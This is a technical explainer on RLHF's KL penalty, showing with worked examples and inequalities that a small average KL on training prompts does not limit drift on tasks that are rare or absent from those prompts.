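# Why a small KL divergence on RLHF training prompts does not bound drift on other tasks

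## What the KL penalty measures and on which prompts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes a language model that already writes fluent text and trains it on people's judgments of its answers. Developers collect human comparisons between answers, fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model only approximates human judgment, and does so poorly for answers unlike those it was trained on. Developers therefore usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from an earlier copy of itself. They quantify this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

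The KL figure is an average over the prompts used in training. If those are mostly English chat requests, a small figure does not by itself show that the model has changed little on code, mathematics or Finnish. Whether a small figure rules out large changes on those tasks is a mathematical question, but only experiments can show whether such changes happen.

### The policy, the reference model and the reward

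A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a response given the prompt is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. The model is therefore a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response *y* to a prompt *x*.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the three usual stages of RLHF. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate human-written answers. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score, *r(x, y)*. Its training treats the difference between the two scores as the log-odds that an annotator prefers the first response. In the last stage, reinforcement learning starts from the SFT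 model, and a frozen copy of that model typically serves as the reference model. Keeping the policy near this copy is worthwhile because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the copy already has the fluency and instruction-following that the reward model assumes.

### Reverse and forward KL

For two distributions P and Q over the same responses, the definition is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

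With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is never negative, and it is zero only if the distributions are equal.

For example, a prompt might have two possible answers, yes and no. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and after training the policy gives yes 0.9 and no 0.1. The log-ratio of policy to reference is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for yes and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for no. Weighting these by the policy's probabilities gives the reverse KL, KL(policy || reference) = 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37 nats. The forward KL, KL(reference || policy), inverts the ratio and weights by the reference's probabilities, which gives 0.51 nats.

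The gap between reverse and forward KL widens when the policy stops giving an answer that the reference gives. If training lowers the probability of "no" to 0.001, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69 nats, and its upper limit in this example is ln 2, or 0.693. The forward KL rises to 2.76 nats and has no upper limit. Reverse KL penalises a lost answer only weakly because it averages over the policy's own outputs, which now rarely include that answer. It penalises a policy heavily for putting a lot of probability where the reference puts little, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as its characteristic property. SFT, by contrast, amounts to minimising a forward KL from the training data to the model.

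### The RLHF objective

The RLHF penalty uses the reverse direction. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \text{policy}(\cdot|x)}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\text{policy}(y|x)}{\text{reference}(y|x)}\,\right]$$

D is the distribution of training prompts, and the coefficient β sets how strongly moving away from the reference is penalized. For each prompt, the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses is exactly the reverse KL. This KL is then averaged over prompts from D.

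If the policy could be any probability distribution over responses, the best policy would be the reference's probability for each response multiplied by exp(*r*/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) proves this. In the example above, moving from even odds to nine to one takes a reward gap of β × ln 9, or about 2.2β. At β = 0.1, that is a gap of about 0.22 points.

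Only the ratio *r*/β matters in that solution, so a β value means little without the scale of the reward. For example, *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) passes the reward through a function that flattens out at high scores, and then needs a smaller β to reach the same KL.

The choice of reference model matters as much. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the reference is the SFT model in the first round and the previous round's checkpoint after that. A small KL in round three therefore means that the policy is close to the round-two model, which may itself be far from the SFT model. If each of three rounds at β = 0.1 reaches its optimum and the resulting policy becomes the next reference, the factors exp(*r*/β) multiply, and the result equals a single round at β = 0.033. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning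 from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same equivalence to compare such "reference resets" with a decreasing β, and finds that the resets work better.

D determines how much weight each prompt gets in the reward term and the KL penalty. A prompt that never occurs in D adds nothing to either, and a rare prompt adds very little. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that over 96% of the prompts for InstructGPT, its instruction-following model, were in English. In an average over that mix, all other languages together get less than 4% of the weight.

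### One training step

Training cannot compute the KL exactly. Ziegler and colleagues' model had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and wrote 24-token continuations, so the exact sum for one prompt would have about 10¹¹³ terms. The program takes samples instead:

1. It draws a batch of prompts from D. Ziegler and colleagues used 512 at a time for summarisation.
2. The current policy writes a response to each prompt.
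3. Both models process the finished response, and the program records the log-probability that each gives to every token in it.
4. For each token, it subtracts the reference's log-probability from the policy's.
5. It sums these differences over the response and averages the sums over the batch.

The reward and the penalty are applied at different points in the response. The reward model in Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues' *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) scores only complete summaries, whereas Ouyang and colleagues apply the KL penalty at each token.

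The figure from step 5 is an average over prompts, weighted by how common they are in D. Within each prompt, it is an average over responses, weighted by how often the policy now gives them, so the vanished "no" barely affects it. Many training programs also divide by the number of tokens, which adds a third average. Suppose the policy and the reference give the same probability to every token in a 500-token solution to a math problem except one decisive token, which the policy makes about 150 times more likely. The log-ratio at that token is 5 nats, but the per-token figure for the response is 0.01 nats.

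The log-ratio for a single sampled response can also be negative when the response is less likely under the policy than under the reference, as with the −1.61 for "no". Only the average over the policy's whole distribution has to be non-negative, so the average over a finite batch can be negative too, as *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out.

This noise is worst when the KL is small. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, tested the plain log-ratio on two bell curves with a true KL of 0.005. The standard deviation of a single sample was 20 times the true KL, so even a batch of 512 would have a standard error of almost 90% of the true KL. Schulman's alternative, the k3 estimator, is (*ρ* − 1) − log *ρ*, where *ρ* is the ratio of the reference's probability to the policy's. It is never negative and has the same average as the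 plain log-ratio. In the yes-or-no example it gives 0.14 for yes and 2.39 for no, and weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 again yields 0.37. On Schulman's bell curves it cut the standard deviation to 1.42 times the true KL.

Even with better estimators, rare responses with very large log-ratios can dominate the variance, as *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) notes. The text must also come from the policy itself. According to the PyTorch documentation, the same calculation on tokens from any other source estimates neither direction of the KL. A developer who runs it on human-written solutions gets a measure of difference between the two models, but it is not comparable with the KL from training.

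### Per token or per response

Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL divergence of 8 nats in some of their runs. This is the total for a 24-token response, or a third of a nat per token. It is a substantial change, since a log-ratio of 8 means that the policy makes a response about 3,000 times as likely as the reference does.

The penalty is a sum over tokens, so it grows with response length. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) analyses this effect for models that reason at length before they answer. At a third of a nat per token, a 1,000-token response would come to 333 nats. Comparisons between papers can therefore be badly wrong if they confuse per-response and per-token figures. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) sets a target KL of 0.1 for an RLHF experiment. Compared with 8 nats per response at a third of a nat per token, this target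 is 80 times stricter if it is per response and only about three times stricter if it is per token.

### What the penalty was for

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) used the earliest of these penalties, a KL term meant to make neural networks keep what they had learned from data. It trained the networks to compose melodies and to generate molecules, with rewards for obeying music theory or for drug-like properties. The networks had no prompts, and the KL compared two distributions over entire sequences, so it covered everything the networks could produce.

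Ziegler and colleagues conditioned the policy on a prompt, so their KL penalty is averaged over prompts from D. They used the penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid and to preserve variety in the responses. In their style tasks, it also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, since the human raters judged only style. Stiennon and colleagues said the penalty was meant to encourage variety and to keep the policy's outputs close to outputs the reward model was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues said it was meant to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. None of these stated purposes concerns performance on unrelated tasks, which Ouyang and colleagues addressed with a separate term computed on pretraining text.

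Researchers still expected the KL penalty to prevent forgetting. Korbak and colleagues present it as a response to "catastrophic forgetting" of the model's original distribution, in which a model rewarded for avoiding toxic text might end up repeating one harmless piece of nonsense. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) calls the penalty common practice and says it should reduce losses on other tasks. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), setting β to zero can lead to catastrophic forgetting, while a positive β keeps the policy close to the base model. The formulas of Korbak and colleagues and of *Binary Rewards*, like those of *Sequence Tutor*, contain no prompt. A KL over a model's entire output constrains the whole model, but the KL in RLHF is conditional on prompts from D, so the claim does not carry over without further argument.

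Drift is any change in the policy's response probabilities relative to the reference model, good or bad. Training is meant to cause some drift. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that for much of a run the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL. Forgetting is a fall in performance on a task that the model could do before the training. A model can drift without forgetting, for instance by giving the same correct answers in a new format.

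An "alignment tax" is the capability a model loses when it is trained to behave better. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used the term for the worry that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones, and Ouyang and colleagues applied it to lower scores on public language benchmarks after RLHF. Bai and colleagues saw broad losses in their small models but "alignment bonuses" at 13 and 52 billion parameters, where RLHF improved results on tasks posed without worked examples and left results with examples about the same.

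### Penalty settings in 2025 and 2026

For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues set a target KL and let a controller adjust β, because runs with the same β but different random seeds had ended at quite different KL values. The controller raises β by at most 2% per update when the measured KL is above the target, and lowers it when the KL is below. Current recipes more often use a small constant β. The β values in the table are not directly comparable because the rewards have different scales.

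| Source | Setting | β or KL target |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | RLHF, 24-token continuations | β adjusted towards 8 nats per response |
| *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* | RLHF | β of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |
| *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* | RLHF, untransformed harmlessness reward | β from 0.169 to 0.32 |
| *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* | RLHF, helpfulness and harmlessness | β adjusted towards a KL of 0.1 |

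According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty to a reference model as of 2026. Practice is more divided in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer and no human preference model is needed. *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods* (Hu, 2025) treats the penalty as typical of both RLHF and RLVR, with exceptions such as DAPO. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a β of 0.001 to train a language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But in his lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert reports that many RLVR recipes for reasoning models have no KL term at all. Among recent systems that use tools, GLM-5's developers dropped the penalty to speed up learning, and Moonshot AI trained its Kimi models from K2 to K3 without one. In experiments for TMax, a recipe for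 agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe uses β = 0.

Lambert's reasons follow from the penalty's original purpose. A program that checks answers is much harder to over-optimise than a reward model, so there is less need to keep the policy where the scorer is reliable. In long tool-using sessions, the more pressing problem is a mismatch between the policy being updated and the slightly different version that generated the text, and newer methods limit that gap instead. For example, *Target Policy Optimization* reports small experiments, trained from scratch, in which GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt, collapses under sparse rewards without a KL term. The term that prevents this, with β = 0.04, measures distance from the policy that generated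 the current batch, so it keeps successive versions of the policy close to each other but does not directly limit the total distance from the starting model.

Developers can log the KL divergence from the reference model without penalising it. Lambert shows a public run in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was trained using GRPO with no KL penalty (β = 0) for about a million episodes. The reward rose throughout, while the KL rose at first and then fluctuated.

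## What a small average KL proves about other prompts

Suppose a developer finishes an RLHF run on English chat prompts, and the log shows an average KL divergence of 0.02 nats per response. The developer would like to infer that the model still writes code and Finnish much as the reference model did. The argument against this inference has four premises:

1. The KL penalty controls an average over the training prompts, D.
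2. That average limits the average KL on another task, T, only in proportion to the density ratio, which is how many times more common a prompt is in T than in D.
3. For many tasks the density ratio is very large or infinite.
4. Nothing else in the training objective limits the policy on those tasks.

If all four premises hold, drift on T can be very large even when the KL on D is small, though a small KL does not predict large drift. Premises 1 and 2 are mathematical, and premise 3 depends on what the training data contains. Premise 4 is the most disputable, because the objective is only one of the things that shape a trained model.

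### What the penalty controls

The penalty is not a cap. Training trades KL against reward at a rate set by β, and it accepts a large KL if the reward is good enough. A limit follows all the same. The reference model has a KL of zero from itself, so its value on the objective is simply its average reward. Any policy that does at least as well on the objective must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_D[\mathrm{KL}]\;\le\;\frac{\text{gain in average reward on }D}{\beta}$$

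With rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.05, the KL can be at most 20 nats per response. The measured KL is often far lower, but both sides of the inequality are averages over D.

A developer can only estimate even this average from a sample. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* separates the error from having few prompts from the error from having few responses to each prompt. The prompt error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, and sampling more responses to the same prompts does not reduce it. With 31,000 prompts, rewards between 0 and 1, a β of 0.05 and log-ratios clipped at ±10, the paper's bound on the prompt error in the average objective is 0.015, with 95% confidence. This bound applies to a policy chosen before the prompts were drawn, and a policy trained on those same prompts needs a looser one. Still, 31,000 prompts are enough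 to estimate an average over D reasonably well, so premise 1 is secure.

### From the training prompts to another task

Write KL(*x*) for the reverse KL at a single prompt *x*, and T(*x*) and D(*x*) for how common the prompt is in the task and in the training data. Let C be the largest value of T(*x*)/D(*x*). Then

$$\mathbb{E}_T[\mathrm{KL}]=\sum_x D(x)\,\frac{T(x)}{D(x)}\,\mathrm{KL}(x)\;\le\;C\sum_x D(x)\,\mathrm{KL}(x)=C\;\mathbb{E}_D[\mathrm{KL}]$$

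The middle step replaces every ratio with the largest one. This is valid because KL(*x*) is never negative, so drift on one prompt cannot cancel drift on another.

In the simplest case, the task's prompts are a slice of D, with the same relative frequencies as in D. If the slice is 4% of D, then C is 25, and the average KL on the task can be up to 25 times the average on D. The average on D alone can't give a tighter bound, because the task average reaches this limit when the policy has drifted only on prompts in the slice.

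A developer who records how the KL varies between prompts can do better. *Generalisation of RLHF* bounds a reward model's error on new data using the average of the squared error, and the same inequality works for the KL:

$$\mathbb{E}_T[\mathrm{KL}]\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D\!\left[\left(\tfrac{T(x)}{D(x)}\right)^2\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[\mathrm{KL}^2]}$$

For a slice that makes up 4% of D, the first factor is 5 instead of 25. If the KL is 0.02 nats at every training prompt, the average on the slice is at most 0.1 nats, compared with 0.5 under the simpler bound. If the mean is still 0.02 nats but all the drift is in the slice, the second factor rises to 0.1 and the limit is 0.5 again. The improvement depends on how evenly drift is spread across the prompts, which the mean does not measure. Both bounds also require every prompt in T to occur in D.

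A small average KL does not show that training has reached the optimal policy. Korbak and colleagues' formula for that policy applies to each prompt separately, regardless of its frequency. At the optimum, the KL would therefore be at most the range of the reward divided by β on every prompt in D, however rare. This bound would be a possible reply to premise 2 if training reached the optimum. But suppose a kind of prompt makes up 0.1% of D and the policy has 20 nats of KL there that do not increase the reward. This lowers the objective by 0.001 × 20 × β, or 0.001 when β is 0.05. If rewards range from 0 to 1, there is very little pressure to remove that KL.

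### A policy with zero penalty

If T contains prompts that never occur in D, C is infinite and the bound is vacuous. A better proof could not fix this, as an example shows. Suppose D contains only English prompts, and a policy matches the reference model on every English prompt but answers "no" to every Finnish one. Its KL penalty is zero and its reward on D equals the reference's, so both models have the same objective value.

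On a Finnish prompt, this policy's KL is minus the logarithm of the probability the reference gives to "no". If that probability is one in a billion, the KL is 20.7 nats, and less likely answers would raise it without limit.

The construction works from any starting policy, including the best one for D. A developer could replace that policy's answers to all other prompts with anything and leave the objective unchanged. The objective therefore has many best policies, which agree on D and differ elsewhere. A lookup table with one row per prompt could implement any of them. Premise 4 concerns whether a neural network would end up at a bad one.

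### From nats to changed answers

Total variation is easier to interpret than KL. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for each response, which equals the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of responses. If the total variation at a prompt is 0.1, the policy's chances of answering correctly, refusing, and answering in the wrong language are each within 10 percentage points of the reference's.

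Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

$$\mathrm{TV}\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

In the earlier yes-or-no example, the probability of "yes" moves from 0.5 to 0.9, so the total variation is 0.4. The reverse KL of 0.37 nats gives an upper bound of 0.43, and the forward KL of 0.51 nats gives a looser bound of 0.51.

For an average over prompts, the argument also needs Jensen's inequality, which says here that the average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) combines this with Pinsker's inequality to turn an average KL into a limit on the average total variation over the same situations. A limit for T therefore needs the average KL on T, which the average KL on D can bound only through the density ratio.

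With an average KL of 0.02 nats on D, Pinsker's inequality limits the average total variation on D to 0.1. A task that makes up 4% of D could have an average KL as high as 0.5 nats, which raises the limit for that task to 0.5. A task that makes up 0.1% could have 20 nats, which raises it to 3.2. Total variation can't exceed 1, so at this average KL on D, the inequality gives no information about any task that makes up less than 1% of D.

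| Task's share of D | Largest possible average KL on the task | Pinsker limit on total variation | Accuracy that could fall to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02 nats | 0.1 | 2% |
| 4% | 0.5 nats | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1% | 2 nats | 1 (empty) | 86% |
| 0.1% | 20 nats | 3.2 (empty) | more than 99.9999% |
| 0% | no limit | none | any |

The last column shows how small the reverse KL can be when a policy loses a skill. Suppose the reference answers correctly with probability *a* on every prompt of the task. Among policies that never answer correctly, the one with the smallest reverse KL drops the correct answers and scales up the wrong ones in proportion, which gives a KL of −ln(1 − *a*) nats. That is half a nat if the reference's accuracy is 39%, and 2.3 nats if it is 90%. Accuracy could therefore fall from 90% to zero on a task that makes up 0.8% of D while the average KL on D stayed at 0.02.

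Bretagnolle and Huber proved a second inequality that is useful for large KL values: TV ≤ 1 − ½exp(−KL). This limit always stays below 1. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026) combines it with Pinsker's and calculates that it becomes the tighter of the two above 1.63 nats. It is little help for small tasks, because the limit is 0.93 at 2 nats and only about one billionth below 1 at 20 nats. Actual changes may be much smaller than these limits. In simulations of a small decision problem, the same paper found the combined limit about ten times too high when the KL was small.

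The ceilings are not always so pessimistic. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) derives the greatest loss of reward that any policy can cause within a given average KL. When the permitted KL *q* is small, this loss is about √(2*q*σ²), where σ² is the variance of the reward. For a model that is right half the time on every prompt, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, an average KL of 0.02 nats allows a loss of 0.1, which is exactly Pinsker's limit. Sabbaghi and colleagues limited the average KL rather than the KL on each prompt so that later fine-tuning could change the policy a great deal on the prompts relevant to its task.

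A KL of 0.02 nats per response is also very low for actual training. Some of Ziegler and colleagues' runs had a target of 8 nats per response. At that KL, Pinsker's upper limit on total variation distance is 2, which is uninformative even for the training prompts because the distance cannot exceed 1. A KL that is large per response can look small when reported per token. When Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on GSM8K under a wide range of settings, most runs ended within 0.3 nats per token of the starting model, but 0.3 nats per token adds up to 30 nats over a 100-token answer. On D, a developer can also watch the reward for separate evidence about the quality of the answers, but the training log has no such measure for tasks outside D.

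### How large the density ratios are

Premise 3 depends on the training data, and Ouyang and colleagues published enough about theirs to estimate some density ratios. Contractors sorted prompts from the reward model's dataset into use cases, and 45.6% were open-ended generation, 4.2% summarisation, 2.6% answering questions from a supplied text, and 1.9% extracting information. If the prompts for reinforcement learning had the same mix, the density ratio would be about 2 for generation, 24 for summarisation and 53 for extraction. With an average KL of 0.02 nats on D, the average KL on extraction could then be as high as about 1.05 nats, and the total variation as high as 0.73.

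These values are the best case, because the density ratio applies to individual prompts. It equals one divided by the category's share of the training prompts only if the task has the same mix of prompts as the training data within that category. A developer who cares about summaries of court judgments has to consider how many of the summarisation prompts were about court judgments, which may be very few.

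The ratio is higher for languages other than English. Their combined share is less than 4%, which gives a ratio above 25, and a language with a hundredth of that share would have a ratio above 2,500. Ouyang and colleagues describe instructions in other languages and instructions about code as very rare in the fine-tuning data. If a developer trains only on school mathematics, as in many RLVR experiments, Finnish correspondence has a share of zero and its ratio is infinite.

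For the rarest kinds of prompt, chance decides whether they appear at all. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts. If these were independent draws from a larger stream of requests, a kind of request that makes up 1 in 100,000 of the stream would be absent with probability

$$(1-0.00001)^{31{,}000}\approx 0.73$$

A kind of request that makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts still has about a 4.5% chance of being absent from a training set of 31,000. Real prompts come in clusters, so one that few people send is more likely to be absent. Ouyang and colleagues kept up to 200 prompts per user and put each user's prompts entirely into the training, validation or test set. If one customer sends nearly all the requests of some kind, those requests enter the training set together or not at all. Even if one prompt of a rare kind is included, a KL of 20 nats on it would raise the average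 over 31,000 prompts by only about 0.0006 nats.

Taken literally, premise 3 covers much more than rare tasks. People seldom type exactly what someone else has typed, so almost any new English chat request is also missing from the 31,000 training prompts. A policy could match the reference on every one of those prompts and do anything on the next request from the same customers. Few people expect this, because they assume the network will treat similar prompts similarly, as neural networks usually do, but the KL on the training prompts does not prove that assumption.

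For ordinary chat, a developer can replace the assumption with a measurement by setting aside some prompts from the same source and computing the KL on them after training. The sampling bound from *Generalisation of RLHF* then applies directly, since the policy does not depend on those prompts. The test still does not measure drift on Finnish prompts if the source contains none.

### A bound that would protect a task

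A guarantee for T has to come from measurements on T. Let B be the range of the reward, meaning the largest possible difference between two responses to the same prompt, and let H be the maximum response length in tokens. Let *k* be the mean per-token forward KL, averaged over T's own prompts and over the responses that the reference model writes to them. Then

$$\left|\,\text{reference's reward on }T-\text{policy's reward on }T\,\right|\;\le\;B\sqrt{\frac{Hk}{2}}$$

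where both rewards are averages. This bound, which Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, state for models that learn one task after another, follows in four steps:

1. Take one prompt and rescale the reward to run from 0 to 1. The average of such a quantity can differ between two distributions by at most their total variation, so the expected reward differs by at most B × TV.
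2. By Pinsker's inequality, this is at most B√(KL/2), where the KL compares the models' probabilities for whole responses.
3. Average over the prompts in T. By Jensen's inequality, the average difference is at most B times the square root of half the average KL on T.
4. Because token log-probabilities add up, the KL for a whole response is a sum of token-level KLs, one for each position, averaged over the partial responses that the reference writes. With H positions and a mean of *k*, the sum is Hk.

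The result does not depend on D. The proof would also work with the reverse KL measured on the policy's own responses to T, but with the forward KL, a developer can generate the reference's responses once, store them, and score the same text with each new checkpoint. Forward KL is also more sensitive to answers the policy has stopped giving, which matters for measuring forgetting.

The bound weakens as the response length H grows. For a reward between 0 and 1, guaranteeing that the policy loses no more than 0.1 requires Hk to be at most 0.02. This allows *k* to be at most about 0.0008 nats per token for 24-token responses, 0.00004 for 500 tokens, and 0.000002 for 10,000 tokens, a plausible length for a reasoning model. Once Hk reaches 2, the bound no longer rules out any loss. That happens at 0.004 nats per token for 500-token responses, and at 0.3 nats per token for any response of seven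 or more tokens.

A general bound based on the total KL is weak for long responses because KL counts every change of wording. A policy that formats its solutions differently and opens each with a new phrase may be tens of nats from the reference while giving the same final answers. Such a bound cannot ignore these changes, because a change at one decisive token can be just as small in the per-token average and still make the answer wrong.

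When a program can check the answers, comparing scores is simpler than measuring the KL on T. For example, a developer can run both models on a thousand coding problems and compare their scores, with a standard error of about two percentage points. Both methods require prompts from T, but the KL is more useful for tasks that can't be scored automatically, and as a warning that answers have changed in some way the test does not cover.

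### Average and worst-case limits

Reinforcement learning theory also has a stricter limit, which applies to the worst-case KL. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) prove a lower bound on an agent's expected reward after an update. The bound subtracts a constant times the largest KL between the old and new policies at any state, meaning any situation in which the agent has to act. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far.

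In RLHF, a limit on the largest KL over all possible prompts would bound drift on every task, because the average KL on a task can never exceed the largest KL at any of its prompts. This bound would not depend on the density ratio, but it would require a separate constraint for every possible prompt. Schulman and colleagues judged this impractical even for simulated robots and used the average KL over the states that the old policy visits, which they describe as a heuristic approximation.

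The comparison between the average and worst-case limits used only cart-pole, a simulation of balancing a pole on a moving cart, because the worst-case limit was too hard to compute on anything larger. The policy was linear with six parameters. It learned somewhat more slowly under the worst-case limit, but otherwise the two limits had a similar effect. This supports using the average limit to keep training stable on one task. It is poor evidence about drift on other tasks, because the experiment tested no other tasks and such a small policy has little freedom to behave well in some situations and badly in others.

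Later work proved guarantees based on the average KL. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves that if an update's average KL is at most δ, the loss in performance is bounded by an amount that depends on δ. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* contains a similar result. Both papers average the KL over the states that the current policy visits on a task, and bound the loss in performance on that same task. The equivalent for RLHF would be a guarantee about reward on D.

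Work on language models has the same gap between theorem and algorithm. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the trust-region bound for RLVR with a maximum over prompts, then replaces the maximum with an average over the batch "for tractability". These methods also limit each update separately, so even keeping the maximum would not cap the total distance from the reference model.

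### What domain-adaptation theory adds

Researchers in domain adaptation study models that are trained on one distribution of inputs, the source, and used on another, the target. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) show that a binary classifier's error on the target is at most the sum of its error on the source, a distance between the two input distributions, and a term for differences between the correct labels in the two domains.

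The same reasoning works for drift, with D as the source, T as the target and the reference model's answers in place of the correct labels. The reference is the same model in both domains, so the label term vanishes and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_T[\mathrm{TV}(x)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_D[\mathrm{TV}(x)]+\mathrm{TV}(D,T)$$

Here TV(*x*) compares the policy with the reference at prompt *x*, and TV(D, T) compares the two prompt distributions. Ben-David and colleagues use 2·TV(D, T) in their theorem, but TV(D, T) is enough for a quantity between 0 and 1.

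This bound adds the distance between the two prompt distributions, whereas the density-ratio bound multiplies by C, and the two are useful in different cases. Suppose 95% of T consists of prompts drawn from D and 5% is in Finnish, which never occurs in D. The density ratio is infinite, but the distance between D and T is 0.05. If the average total variation on D is at most 0.1, then on T it is at most 0.15. For the Finnish prompts alone, the distance is 1, so the bound rules nothing out. For the task that makes up 4% of D, the distance is 0.96, so the density-ratio limit of 0.5 is tighter. Average KL has no additive bound of this kind because KL has no upper limit, so 5% of the prompts can make the average arbitrarily large.

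Ben-David and colleagues consider the plain distance too strict, because it counts differences between domains that no classifier in the class under consideration could detect. They replace it with a divergence that is small when every pair of models in that class disagrees about equally often in both domains. This is close to what a developer needs, since the policy and the reference are two models from one class, and drift is their disagreement.

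For large networks, however, this divergence is hard to keep small. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a closely related quantity by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If it succeeds, the domains count as far apart. A classifier can distinguish Finnish from English, or code from chat, almost perfectly. The estimate of the divergence also has an error term that grows with the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With 31,000 prompts from each domain, this term alone exceeds 1 once the VC dimension passes about 90, and networks with billions of parameters have far larger VC dimensions.

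A much smaller class of policies might give a useful bound. RLHF starts at the reference model and takes a limited number of steps, so it can reach only some of the policies that the network could represent. There may be no policy among these that answers English prompts as before but answers every Finnish prompt with "no".

Premise 4 leaves this out. It is correct about the plain RLHF objective, because the reward term and the penalty are both averages over D. An objective with a further term on other text, such as the pretraining term that Ouyang and colleagues added, is an exception. The dispute is about whether the objective is the right place to look for a limit on drift. The same parameters produce the answers to every prompt, so an update on one kind of prompt can restrain or alter the answers to another.

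## How training on some prompts changes answers to others

A neural network uses the same weights for English and Finnish, so a gradient step on an English prompt usually changes the Finnish answers too, in a way that depends on the English update. This weakens premise 4, that nothing else limits the policy outside D. But shared weights do not by themselves bound the drift in Finnish, because they also let training on English change the Finnish answers.

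### One gradient step

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how learning from one example changes a model's predictions on others. In reinforcement learning, a step on a single response works as follows:

1. The policy writes a response *y* to a training prompt *x*. The program computes the advantage *A*, which is how much better the response scored than expected for that prompt.
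2. The program computes the gradient *g* of the log-probability of *y*. This is a list with one number per parameter, giving how fast the log-probability would change if that parameter increased.
3. It adds η*Ag* to the parameters, where η is the learning rate.
4. Another prompt *x′* with a possible response *y′* has its own gradient, *g′*. Its log-probability changes by roughly the parameter change times *g′*, summed over all parameters.

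Putting these together gives

$$\Delta\log\text{policy}(y'|x')\;\approx\;\eta\,A(x,y)\,K,\qquad K=\sum_k g_k\,g'_k$$

K, the inner product of the two gradients, is called the kernel. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) gives the result in this form for RLVR. The error is proportional to η², so the approximation is good when the step is small enough.

Ren and Sutherland's equation, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates for the first token of a response, has three factors. One is the error signal, the direction in which training pushes the model's raw token scores (logits) at the training prompt. Another, the kernel, converts that signal into a change in the logits at the other prompt. The last converts the change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. Because probabilities must sum to one, a token can lose probability merely because the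 update raised a different token's logit.

K is near zero if the two responses depend on different parameters, or if the products cancel in the sum. Reinforcing *y* makes *y′* more likely if K is positive and less likely if K is negative. Either change can help or harm, depending on whether *y′* is a correct answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that harmful influence between responses causes some hallucinations, in which a fine-tuned model may answer question A with phrases or facts from the response to question B.

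K may not be close to zero for unrelated prompts, even though two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost perpendicular. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) derives the kernel equation for a reward with a KL penalty and splits the kernel into two parts. One part depends on the features, the vectors that the network computes for each context and that its last layer uses to score the tokens. If two contexts have similar features, this part raises the same token in both, even if the contexts are about different things. The average cosine similarity between the features of different samples was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The least similar pairs scored 0.25 and 0.04, respectively.

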